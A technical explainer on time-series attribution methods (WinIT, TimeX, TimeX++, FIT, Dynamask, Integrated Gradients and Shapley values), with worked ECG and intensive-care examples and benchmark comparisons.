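# Explaining time-series models by their important windows: WinIT, TimeX and TimeX++, and what their benchmarks show

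## What does it mean to explain a time-series model by its important windows?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a heart trace, the vital signs of a patient in intensive care or the sensor readings of a boiler. Neural networks often classify and forecast such series accurately, but their output doesn't show which measurements it depended on. Attribution methods try to show this by scoring how important each measurement was to a single prediction. The best-known ones come from work on images and text, and since about 2020 researchers have built others for time series in particular. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) proposed WinIT, which measures how predictions change when generated values replace a stretch of real ones. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model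 Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues) proposed TimeX, which trains a second network to imitate the first on masked inputs. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt that idea on the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory. All three papers report better results than general-purpose methods achieve. How much those results matter depends on what makes an explanation good, which is easiest to see in a concrete case.

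### One second of an ECG

The MIT-BIH database holds electrocardiograms (ECGs) of 47 people, recorded at 360 measurements per second. Queen and colleagues cut them into 92,511 one-second samples of 360 time steps and trained a network to tell normal beats from two abnormal kinds, left and right bundle branch block. In a bundle branch block, the electrical signal reaches one side of the heart late. Cardiologists recognise the delay from the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears in the trace as the main chambers contract.

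Suppose the network labels one sample "left bundle branch block" with a probability of 0.95. This trained network is the explained model, which some papers call the reference model or the black box. Each of the 360 values is an observation, the value of one sensor at one time step. A hospital ECG with twelve leads would have 12 × 360 = 4,320 observations. An attribution map is a table of the same shape as the input that gives every observation a score. A mask is a table of zeros and ones, or of probabilities, that marks which observations to keep. Keeping only the 36 highest-scored observations, for example, turns a map into a mask. Removing an observation means replacing it with zero, an average, noise or a generated value so that its information is lost.

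Faithfulness is how closely the map reflects what the model being explained relies on. This is different from how well the map matches a cardiologist's understanding of the heartbeat. A cardiologist will approve of a map that highlights the QRS complex, and Queen and colleagues use the QRS complex as the ground-truth explanation for the two abnormal classes. (They leave normal beats out of this comparison because a normal label rests on the absence of a sign, which is hard to locate in the signal.) But the network may have learned to classify from the T wave, the slower bump after the spike, whose shape a bundle branch block also alters. A faithful map would then highlight the T wave and score badly against the ground truth.

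Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish explaining the model from explaining the task. To explain the model, the highlighted part must be sufficient for the model's output, whether or not it is sufficient for the true label. The difficulty remains with synthetic data. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that a network is not guaranteed to use the signal planted in the data, even when researchers know exactly where it is.

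The alternative is to test the model directly, by removing highly scored observations and watching the output. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares removal in order of importance with removal in random order on 30 sales series drawn at random from 174,685. The attribution order does clearly better on average, though individual series differ a good deal from that average. But beating a random order is a weak test, and removal tests need not agree with the ground truth, so a removal test can't replace a comparison with the ground truth, or the reverse. In the controlled experiments of *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), the attributions frequently scored better for one class in removal tests and for the other class when compared with the planted signal.

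The usual measure of agreement with the ground truth is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Observations that score above a chosen cut-off count as highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted observations that belong to the ground truth, and recall is the share of the ground truth that is highlighted. If the QRS complex covers 45 of the 360 observations, and the 60 highest-scored observations include 30 of them, precision is 30/60 = 0.5 and recall is 30/45 = 0.67. A lower cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall for every cut-off, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking, the area is roughly the share of observations that belong to the ground truth, here 45/360 = 0.125. Because this share varies between datasets, an AUPRC of 0.4 can be good on one and poor on another.

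### Why time series are hard

Neighbouring observations carry much the same information. At 360 measurements per second, the value at step 100 is close to the average of the values at steps 99 and 101, so a network loses almost no information if that one value is removed. Someone who removed observations one at a time might conclude that no part of the QRS complex matters, even though the complex as a whole determines the label. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem when they tested their own method in *What went wrong and when?*, so they carried the previous value forward instead of deleting a single measurement.

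An observation can also affect predictions after a delay. Suppose a hospital monitor updates a patient's risk every hour. A fall in blood pressure at two o'clock may raise the estimate only at five, once other readings have confirmed it, so a comparison of the two o'clock predictions will miss the effect. Leung and colleagues designed WinIT for such delays. An observation's importance can depend on its context as well. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, imagine a trading rule that sells just after a price peak and buys just after a trough. Recognising a peak takes three consecutive prices, so no single price accounts for the decision, yet a general-purpose method treats the three as unrelated inputs.

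Removing a window can also create an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on such an out-of-distribution input may be unreliable. For example, setting the QRS complex to zero replaces the heartbeat's spike with a flat line. If the probability of "left bundle branch block" then drops from 0.95 to 0.40, the drop may come from the lost information or from the unusual trace, and the drop alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

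Keeping only the highlighted part is no safer. Liu and colleagues note that the training data contains whole series, not isolated pieces; padding a piece with random noise reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The replacement value can also bias a test towards particular classes. Baer et al. (2025) warn in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that if a classifier has learned to associate zeros with one class, how well a removal test works may depend on which class the model predicted. For example, if the classifier treats flat traces as normal heartbeats, that alone might make a map for an arrhythmia look excellent and a map for a normal beat look useless.

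### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

The time-series methods usually compete with two older, general-purpose approaches. One starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an observation changes. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their method, Integrated Gradients (IG), therefore adds up gradients along the straight path from a baseline input x′, which represents the absence of information, to the real input x:

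$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output, i is an observation, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so IG gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. With several observations, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

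An example with two inputs shows how IG divides credit between them. Let F be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the path from baseline to input, x₁ = α and x₂ = 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller. The gradient of F is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and IG gives the scores (1, 0).

An IG attribution depends on the baseline as well as the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). IG gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Both are correct, because each compares the input with a different baseline. The usual baseline for time series is all zeros, so the path from baseline to input consists of scaled-down copies of the series. Jang and colleagues object that these copies all preserve the relations between earlier and later values, so IG never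 tests what happens when those relations break. They add that the copies may be out-of-distribution. IG also multiplies the integral by the difference between the input and the baseline, so an observation equal to its baseline value scores zero however the network uses it. With a zero baseline, IG therefore cannot highlight a flat stretch at zero, even though a flat stretch where a wave should be may be what shows that a heartbeat is abnormal.

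The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use it to divide a prediction among inputs. Add the observations one by one, record how much the output changes as observation i joins, and average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

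N is the set of all n observations, and v(S) is the output when only those in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order. In the earlier example, the minimum function is evaluated at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). If x₁ joins first, the minimum stays at 0, and x₂ then raises it to 1 and gets the credit. In the opposite order, x₁ gets the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives (½, ½), whereas IG gave (1, 0). Both pairs add up to 1, so completeness is not enough to determine which is right, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference "somewhat subjective".

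Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for an ECG because one second of it has 2³⁶⁰ subsets of observations, so practical methods sample a few orders or approximate. Defining v(S) is a deeper problem, since a network that expects 360 values cannot run on 200. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the observations that are present, and the common shortcut for estimating it treats the observations as independent. Observations in a heart trace are strongly dependent, and mixing real values with substituted ones can produce a series that jumps at every step. Sarpong and Commey give a simple example in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, but the calculation still runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

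### What the 2020 benchmark found

The time-series methods grew partly out of a discouraging result in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020). They generated 70 synthetic datasets with 50 sensors and 50 time steps per sample. They put the signal in known positions, usually by adding a constant to certain observations in one class and subtracting it in the other. They then trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, reported on those that classified more than 95% of samples correctly, and applied ten attribution methods, including plain gradients, IG and sampled Shapley values.

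Most combinations of network and attribution method failed. The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every sensor at those steps, informative or not. Removing the highest-scored observations often lowered accuracy hardly faster than removing random ones. Precision and recall depended more on the type of network than on the attribution method. Ismail and colleagues also found that the methods with the steepest loss of accuracy under removal mostly had the lowest precision and recall. They replaced the removed values with draws from the known distribution of the data, so unrealistic inputs cannot explain this result.

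They improved the maps a good deal by scoring time steps first, then sensors within the important steps, and multiplying the two scores. The result does not fully apply to the heartbeat case, because a single-lead ECG has only one observation at each time step and so leaves no sensors to confuse. The study is also six years old and tested none of the methods designed for time series, so it shows why researchers looked for better methods but not how well those methods work.

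### FIT and Dynamask

Two early products of that search turn up as baselines again and again. FIT (Feature Importance in Time), by Tonekaboni and colleagues, suits models that issue a new prediction at every time step. It scores newly arrived observations by how much of the change in the prediction at that same step they explain:

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\bigr)$$

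KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula uses it to measure the whole change since the previous step, then subtracts what remains unexplained when only the observations in S are available and a generative model fills in the rest. Suppose a patient's risk of death rises from 0.2 to 0.8 within an hour, and the new heart rate alone would have brought it to 0.7. The whole change is then 0.83, the unexplained remainder is 0.03, and the heart rate scores about 0.81. Comparing across only one step works poorly when effects are delayed. On synthetic data, Leung and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.803 for FIT when the label changed at the moment of a spike, but only 0.002 when there was a delay between the two.

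Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, fits a separate mask to each input by gradient descent. Each observation x gets a coefficient m between 0 and 1, and the method blends x with the average μ of its neighbours in time, as m·x + (1 − m)·μ. An observation of 5 among neighbours that average 2 stays at 5 if m = 1, becomes 3.5 if m = 0.5 and becomes 2 if m = 0. Dynamask seeks coefficients that leave the model's prediction nearly unchanged, under a penalty that pushes a chosen fraction of them to 1 and the rest to 0. An optional second penalty discourages jumps between consecutive coefficients. The resulting mask is nearly binary and easy to read. In a synthetic test where one of three sensors mattered at each moment, so that a third of observations were important, Dynamask marked 32% as important and IG marked 87%. The gap in AUPRC was smaller, 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for IG, because AUPRC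 measures how well the scores rank the observations, not how many scores exceed a fixed threshold.

### What "segment-based" covers

Several of these methods mostly score single observations, although people describe them as finding important windows or segments. A window is a run of consecutive time steps with a fixed maximum length, and a segment is a contiguous stretch of any length treated as one unit. WinIT uses windows in its calculation but returns one score per observation (or per group of sensors at one time step). TIMING, by Jang and colleagues, hides whole segments at random while it computes gradients, but also scores single observations.

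TimeX and TimeX++ also output a probability for every observation. Their maps look like segments because training penalises differences between consecutive probabilities. For seven time steps, the mask 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 contains two jumps and the mask 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 contains six. Both keep three observations, but the unbroken one has a smaller penalty. Crabbé and van der Schaar, whose optional penalty has the same form, fairly describe it as either a prior belief about importance or a preference of the user. A QRS complex is an unbroken stretch, so the penalty gives a method an advantage on the ECG ground truth even if the network relies on a few scattered points.

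Only some later methods score segments as units, for instance by making each segment a player in the Shapley calculation. Ten segments have 1,024 subsets instead of 2³⁶⁰, which makes the sum manageable, but the map can't show differences within a segment. If one segment contains the whole QRS complex and the network uses only the last hundredth of a second of that complex, the entire complex still receives the same score.

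## How does WinIT score an observation over a window of predictions?

WinIT explains models that make a new prediction at every time step, such as a monitor that updates a patient's risk of death each hour. It scores an observation by its effect on the prediction at the same step and on the next few. The main difficulty, which any removal method faces, is that later values often repeat earlier ones. Leung and colleagues address this by removing whole stretches of a sensor's readings and subtracting one result from another.

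### Why WinIT subtracts

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 80 in hours 1 and 2, then 120 in hours 3, 4 and 5. At hour 5 the model predicts a 0.80 risk of death, but it would have predicted 0.50 if the heart rate had stayed at 80. Replacing only the hour 3 reading with 80 barely changes the prediction, because the readings at hours 4 and 5 are still 120. The same happens if only the hour 4 or hour 5 reading is replaced, as it did with single values of the QRS complex. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in forecasting, where scoring inputs one at a time gives too little credit to information that another input can replace.

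WinIT instead removes the sensor from some hour a up to the hour b of the prediction, and compares the model's output before and after:

$$i(S)_a^b = \lVert P - Q \rVert_1$$

S is the sensor, or a group of sensors. P is the prediction at b made from all the real observations, and Q is the prediction when generated values replace those of S from a to b. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between P and Q over the classes. If the risk of death falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the probability of survival rises from 0.20 to 0.50, so i is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60.

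The effect of removing hours 3 to 5 belongs to three readings together. To isolate the first, WinIT subtracts the effect of removing only hours 4 and 5. In general, the importance of S at time a for the prediction at time b is

$$I(S,a,b)=\begin{cases} i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b & \text{if } a<b<a+N\\[2pt] i(S)_b^b & \text{if } a=b\end{cases}$$

where N is the window size, which limits how far back from a prediction WinIT looks. With N = 4, the prediction at hour 5 depends on removals that start at hours 2, 3, 4 and 5:

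| Hours removed | Heart rates the generator has seen | i | Score of the first hour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |
| 3–5 | 80, 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| 4–5 | 80, 80, 120 | 0.05 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 |
| 5 | 80, 80, 120, 120 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Once the generator's input includes a reading of 120, it generates further readings of about 120, and the prediction hardly changes. If the input includes only readings of 80, it generates readings of about 80 and the risk falls to 0.50. Nearly all the credit therefore goes to hour 3, when the heart rate changed. Leung and colleagues intend this because they want the score to mark when the change that moved the prediction happened.

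That moment may differ from when the model uses the information. A model that used only the latest heart rate would produce the same table, because the generated value for hour 5 is about 120 if the generator is given hour 3 and about 80 if it isn't. WinIT would give hour 3 a score of 0.55 even though the model never uses that reading. The scores therefore reflect how predictable the data are as well as what the model does. This may make them more useful to a doctor who wants to know when the trouble began, but they aren't strictly faithful to the model.

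### What the scores add up to

The four scores in the table sum to 0 + 0.55 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.60, which is exactly the effect of removing the sensor over the whole window. This always holds, because each term that one score subtracts reappears with a plus sign in the next:

$$\sum_{a=b-N+1}^{b} I(S,a,b) = \bigl[i(S)_{b-N+1}^b - i(S)_{b-N+2}^b\bigr] + \dots + \bigl[i(S)_{b-1}^b - i(S)_b^b\bigr] + i(S)_b^b = i(S)_{b-N+1}^b$$

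All the terms cancel except the first. This result resembles the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, but it holds for only one sensor at a time. If two sensors interact, their totals may not add up to the effect of removing both.

WinIT then averages over predictions to give each observation a single score:

$$\text{score}(S,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} I(S,\,a,\,a+k), \qquad M=\min(N,\;T-a+1)$$

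T is the last time step, and M is the number of predictions averaged, which is N except near the end of the series, where fewer remain. With N = 4, the score for the hour 3 heart rate averages its importance for the predictions at hours 3, 4, 5 and 6. If those four values are 0.10, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.55, the score is 0.40. Leung and colleagues also tried the largest value instead of the mean. The mean did somewhat better in removal tests on intensive-care data, and they suggest that an observation that matters for several predictions is more important than one that matters for only one.

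The averaged map shows which readings mattered for the predictions that followed them. A doctor is likely to want to know why the risk is high now, which requires the unaveraged scores I(S,a,b) with b fixed at the current hour. The newest readings also have fewer predictions to average over. The final reading in a series has only one, so its score can't include any delayed effect. With hourly data and N = 10, a reading's score is complete only nine hours later.

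### What a negative score means

A score is negative when removing a longer stretch changes the prediction less than removing a shorter one. Suppose a loose sensor records a heart rate of 180 at hour 3, then 80 again at hours 4 and 5. The model correctly keeps the risk at 0.20. If WinIT removes hours 4 and 5, the generator continues from 180 with more high values, the risk rises to 0.50 and i is 0.60. If it removes hour 3 as well, the generator continues from the earlier reading of 80, the risk stays at 0.20 and i is 0. The false reading therefore scores 0 − 0.60 = −0.60. The normal reading at hour 4 gets a high positive score because the model uses it to discount the false one.

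Scores can also be negative by chance, because each score is the difference between two estimates based on random samples. The effects of two readings can also offset each other, so that removing both changes the prediction less than removing only one.

The absolute differences in i discard the direction of a change, so a negative score does not mean that the observation lowered the risk. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.50 and a rise from 0.20 to 0.50 both give 0.60. Jang and colleagues class WinIT among the unsigned methods, which measure only the size of an effect. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, consider this a serious shortcoming in patient monitoring, where staff need to know whether a reading points to recovery or decline. Their method gives the newest readings signed Shapley values that add up to the change in the prediction caused by those readings.

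### Where the replacement values come from

WinIT needs a second model to supply plausible values for the stretches it removes. For each sensor, Leung and colleagues train a small gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a series step by step and keeps a running summary. This generator takes everything up to hour a − 1 and outputs a normal distribution for the sensor's values over the next N steps. WinIT draws three samples from this distribution, runs the explained model on each and averages the predictions to get Q. Drawing more samples made little difference.

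The distribution has a diagonal covariance, so the sampled values vary around their means independently of one another. The sampled readings for a sensor that really drifts smoothly can therefore be jagged. Averaging the predictions smooths the output but doesn't make any of the three inputs more realistic.

A bigger problem is that the generator receives only the sensor readings from before hour a, while the explained model also receives the other sensors' real values between a and b. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops suddenly from 120/80 to 80/50. To remove the lower (diastolic) figure, WinIT replaces the values near 50 with values near 80, because nothing in the earlier readings predicted the drop. The upper (systolic) figure stays at its real value of 80. The model's input then contains two nearly equal pressures, which doesn't happen in a living person with a normal pulse. This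 makes the input out-of-distribution, the problem that generated values are supposed to reduce.

Correlated sensors can also make scores too low. If the model can detect the drop in pressure from either figure, removing only one doesn't change the prediction. Both figures then get low scores, although the drop decided the outcome. WinIT's subtraction solves this problem when information is repeated over time, but not when it is repeated across sensors. Removing related sensors together as a group is one solution, and the definition of S allows it, but someone has to choose the groups. Leung and colleagues removed one sensor at a time in all their experiments.

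FIT, the earlier method by Tonekaboni and colleagues, instead uses a generator that models the correlations between sensors at the current step and fills in missing sensors from the values of those present. This makes the generated combinations more realistic, but it doesn't solve the problem of low scores. If the generator can infer the diastolic figure from the systolic one, it will reproduce the drop, and removing the diastolic figure will change the prediction even less. The choice of generator depends on whether the purpose is to find what the model uses or what information no other sensor supplies.

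*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) recommends conditioning on all the remaining inputs. It supports this with a test on forecasts from two time steps, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ partly depends on x₁. The forecast used only x₂ in the first case and both values in the second. WinIT gave x₁ a score of 0.00 in both cases, so it missed a real effect in the second. In a third case, x₂ was an exact multiple of x₁, and the formula contained x₁ in a term that was always zero on real data. WinIT again gave x₁ a score of 0.00, while Integrated Gradients gave it 0.20.

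The paper takes this as a sign that WinIT avoids false credit but misses real effects as a result. The evidence for that is thin, because a method that always gave x₁ a score of zero would have produced the same three results. The result for the first case also conflicts with WinIT's formula, which should give x₁ a positive score, as it did for hour 3 in the heart-rate example. Knowing x₁ helps a generator guess x₂, so removing both values should on average change the forecast more than removing x₂ alone. A two-step series is also a harsh test, because the generator has no past from which to generate the first value.

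### Distance measure, window size and cost

Leung and colleagues compared the sum of absolute differences with two other measures of the distance between P and Q: the KL divergence, which FIT uses, and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint. KL gives much more weight to extreme changes than the sum of absolute differences does. When the probability of death falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the sum of absolute differences is 0.60 and the KL divergence is 0.19. When it falls from 0.80 to 0.01, the sum is 1.58 and the KL divergence is 3.19, about 17 times its earlier value.

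In practice the choice hardly mattered. The test removed each patient's 50 highest-scored observations in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and measured the drop in a mortality model's AUC, a standard measure of how well the model separates patients who die from those who survive. The AUC fell by 0.076 with absolute differences and by 0.072 with either alternative, a gap smaller than the standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.007.

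The window size, N, matters more. An observation whose effect comes d steps later can get credit only if N is at least d + 1. On synthetic data with a delay of two steps, performance rose substantially as N grew to 3 and then levelled off. It also rose and levelled off on MIMIC-III, in a test of N from 1 to 20. These results suggest choosing a generous window, and Leung and colleagues use N = 10 for their main comparisons. But the plateau between 10 and 20 hours doesn't show whether a longer window would capture slower effects, such as those of a drug that takes two days to work. Leung and colleagues name the lack of an automatic way to choose N as one of the method's two main limits.

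A larger window also takes more computation, because the algorithm runs the explained model once per sample for every sensor, time step and stretch length. With N = 10 and three samples, a MIMIC-III patient with 28 sensors and 48 hourly readings requires about 36,500 runs. Leung and colleagues found that run time grows in proportion to N. The calculations for each sensor are independent, so they can run in parallel.

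Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, timed WinIT and other methods on five forecasting and classification networks. On a simple linear network, WinIT took 2.8 minutes and feature ablation, which removes one observation at a time, took 1.8. On a transformer, they took 6.2 and 5.2 minutes. The two-stage method of Ismail and colleagues, which scores time steps before sensors, took 176 minutes on the linear network and 1,002 on the transformer. Although WinIT was much faster than the two-stage method, Islam and Fox replaced its moving window with single removals in their own method, partly to save computation and partly to avoid having to choose N.

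Training the generators is a separate step that takes about 36 hours for MIMIC-III, covering all sensors and all five splits of the training data, according to the documentation that Leung, Rooke and colleagues published with their code. A hospital would do this once, not for every patient. Kim and colleagues nevertheless consider generative models too slow for real-time monitoring, and their method carries the last known value forward instead.

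### Models that predict only once

WinIT's formulas are written for models that make a prediction at every time step. The heartbeat classifier from the ECG example outputs a single label after processing all 360 values. For this classifier, the average over predictions has only one term, the importance for the final output, and an observation outside the last N steps gets no score. Covering the whole heartbeat would require N = 360 and a generator that can produce a full second of ECG without any earlier values as input.

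One could instead feed the classifier progressively longer initial segments of the heartbeat and treat its outputs as a series of predictions, but the early outputs may be meaningless because the classifier was trained only on complete heartbeats. WinIT is much better suited to hourly risk scores and fault monitors than to the classification of finished recordings, for which TimeX and TimeX++ were designed. Later work has continued to address monitoring. For example, *Delta-XAI* adapts 14 existing explanation methods to explain changes between predictions.

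### Spike, Delayed Spike and State

Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on three synthetic datasets with known ground truth, two of them from Tonekaboni and colleagues. In Spike, each sample has three independent sensors and 80 time steps. The background signal at each step depends on earlier values and random noise, and two of the sensors also have a linear trend. Random spikes appear in all three sensors. The label is 0 until the first spike in the first sensor and 1 from then on, so one of the 240 observations is the ground truth. Delayed Spike is the same except that the label changes two steps after the spike.

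The State dataset is harder. Three sensors follow a hidden process that switches between two states over 200 time steps. The label depends on the second sensor in one state and on the third in the other. The ground truth is the relevant sensor's observations when the state changes.

The explained model was a GRU in each case. The comparison included four methods besides WinIT, FIT, Dynamask and IG. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the observations. GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines to approximate Shapley values. Feature occlusion replaces an observation with random values, and its augmented version draws the replacements from the training data. The AUPRC values were as follows:

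| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT (N = 10) | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.021 |
| IG | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.027 |

The delay makes FIT and both occlusion methods fail because they compare predictions only at the time step of the observation itself. The prediction doesn't change when the spike arrives, so FIT has no change to attribute to it. The prediction changes two steps later, but by then FIT is scoring newer observations. In 2020, a reviewer of the paper by Tonekaboni and colleagues raised this problem with the example of a model that reacts only when a sensor reads 1 twice in a row. FIT would credit the second reading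 and ignore the first. Tonekaboni and colleagues replied in their discussion that handling delayed effects would require comparing predictions further apart and using a generator that covers several steps, and WinIT does both.

AUPRC exaggerates the gap between WinIT and the gradient methods. When only one observation is correct, AUPRC is 1 if the method ranks it first, 0.25 if second and 0.17 if third. On Delayed Spike, IG ranked the correct observation third on average out of 240, mostly because it also highlighted later spikes in the same sensor. FIT ranked it 168th, worse than a random ranking would. DeepLIFT's average rank was 1.3, and its AUPRC of 0.883 had a standard deviation of 0.143 across the five training splits, so WinIT's lead over it is uncertain.

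Delayed Spike shows that looking at later predictions helps, but it hardly tests the subtraction. The spikes are added to single time steps after the series has been generated, so they don't affect later values. A method that removed one value at a time and measured the effect on the next ten predictions should also find the spike. The sensors are also independent, so a generator that ignores the other sensors does no worse.

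State is closer to real data in both respects. A new state lasts for a while, so later values also reflect the change, and the averages of the two sensors that determine the label both shift by 2 when the state switches. WinIT scores 0.260 on State, slightly ahead of FIT and slightly behind Dynamask, whose score depends heavily on how the calculation treats ties. The gradient methods score about 0.02.

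Gradient methods can score poorly on this test even if they find what the model uses. At every step in a state, the label is random, with a probability that depends on the relevant sensor's current value, so a network that has learned the rule should rely on that sensor throughout. But the ground truth marks observations as important only when the state changes, and Tonekaboni and colleagues fault gradient methods for continuing to highlight the right sensor afterwards. The test therefore favours methods that explain why predictions changed, as FIT and WinIT are meant to do, over methods that explain each prediction on its own.

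The event that matters in State is a shift in the level of several sensors, and the ground truth has to assign it to a single time step. Leung and colleagues list this as the second main limitation of their method, since a map with one score per observation does not identify trends or larger patterns. They would like future explanations to describe those directly.

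## How does TimeX learn masks and a latent space of explanations?

Leung and colleagues wanted explanations that describe patterns as well as single observations, and TimeX partly provides them. It trains a network to produce a mask for a whole series at once, favours masks made of unbroken stretches, and places similar explanations near each other in a latent space so that people can compare them. To deal with out-of-distribution inputs, WinIT tries to fill gaps with realistic values, whereas TimeX trains a copy of the explained model to handle the gaps.

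Queen and colleagues divide the model being explained into two parts. The encoder G turns a series into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the predictor F turns the embedding into class probabilities. The space of embeddings is called the latent space. TimeX leaves both parts unchanged and trains three new ones: a generator that outputs the mask, a copy of the encoder that processes the masked series, and a new predictor on top of the copy. The copied encoder and the new predictor form the surrogate.

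### The generator and its two penalties

The generator is a transformer. In the ECG example, it takes the 360 values of a heartbeat and outputs the probability of keeping each one. These 360 probabilities are the attribution map. During training, TimeX also uses them to draw random masks, so an observation with a probability of 0.9 stays in about nine draws out of ten. If the surrogate's performance depends on an observation with a probability of only 0.2, most draws will remove it and the surrogate will do badly, which pushes the generator to raise the probability.

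This procedure comes from Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, who used it to find the parts of a graph, such as a molecule, that determine its label. TimeX also takes over their penalty on the probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_m=\sum_{t,k}\left[p_{t,k}\log\frac{p_{t,k}}{r}+(1-p_{t,k})\log\frac{1-p_{t,k}}{1-r}\right]$$

Here p is the probability of keeping the observation of sensor k at time t, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Each term is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with keep probability p and the other with keep probability r. It is zero when p = r and grows as p moves away from r. When p is 0.9, the term is 0.37 if r is 0.5 and 1.76 if r is 0.1.

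Queen and colleagues varied r from 0.1 to 0.9 on SeqComb-UV, a synthetic dataset in which two rising or falling stretches determine the class. AUPRC was lower at low values of r and stable above 0.4. Miao and colleagues found a similarly broad range, 0.5 to 0.9, for graphs. TimeX uses 0.5 in every main experiment except on PAM, a dataset of body-sensor recordings, where it uses 0.1. The advice to lower r when the signal is sparse needs some caution, because the signal in SeqComb-UV covers only 20 to 40 of 200 observations, yet values of r near that share did worse than 0.5.

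The second penalty favours connected masks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{con}=\frac{1}{T\times d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{(p_{t,k}-p_{t+1,k})^2}$$

T is the number of time steps and d the number of sensors. The square root of a square is the absolute value, so the penalty adds up the absolute changes between neighbouring probabilities. It is 2/7 for the earlier seven-step mask with two jumps and 6/7 for the one with six. A gradual rise from 0 to 1 adds as much to the penalty as a sudden one, so the penalty discourages repeated switching but not gradual edges. It also treats each sensor separately, so highlighting two sensors at the same moment doesn't lower it.

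Miao and colleagues avoided any such assumption about the shape of an explanation. On graphs, their method beat others that required small or connected explanations, even when the true explanation had that shape. Queen and colleagues reintroduced the assumption as a penalty because they wanted explanations of time series to be connected and visually easy to read. Their ablations, which remove parts of the method to see what each contributes, never remove this penalty. Liu and colleagues removed it from TimeX++, and AUPRC on the ECG data fell from 0.660 to 0.607, though the penalty suits this data because the QRS complex is unbroken.

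### Why the mask is binary

TimeX uses a binary mask, which either keeps an observation or removes it, instead of the simpler option of multiplying each observation by its probability. Shrinking a value changes the shape of the series without necessarily removing the information. Queen and colleagues show this with a toy case in which the label depends on one observation being larger than all the others. Suppose that the peak is 10 and another observation is 2. A continuous mask could multiply the peak by 0.4 and the other value by 0.9, giving 4 and 1.8. The peak is still the largest, so the surrogate can still predict the label, but the mask ranks the wrong observation higher.

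But binary masks are hard to train with gradient descent, which depends on how a small change in each probability would affect the loss. If TimeX rounded the probabilities, a rise from 0.70 to 0.71 would leave the mask unchanged, so the gradient would be zero and the generator would learn nothing.

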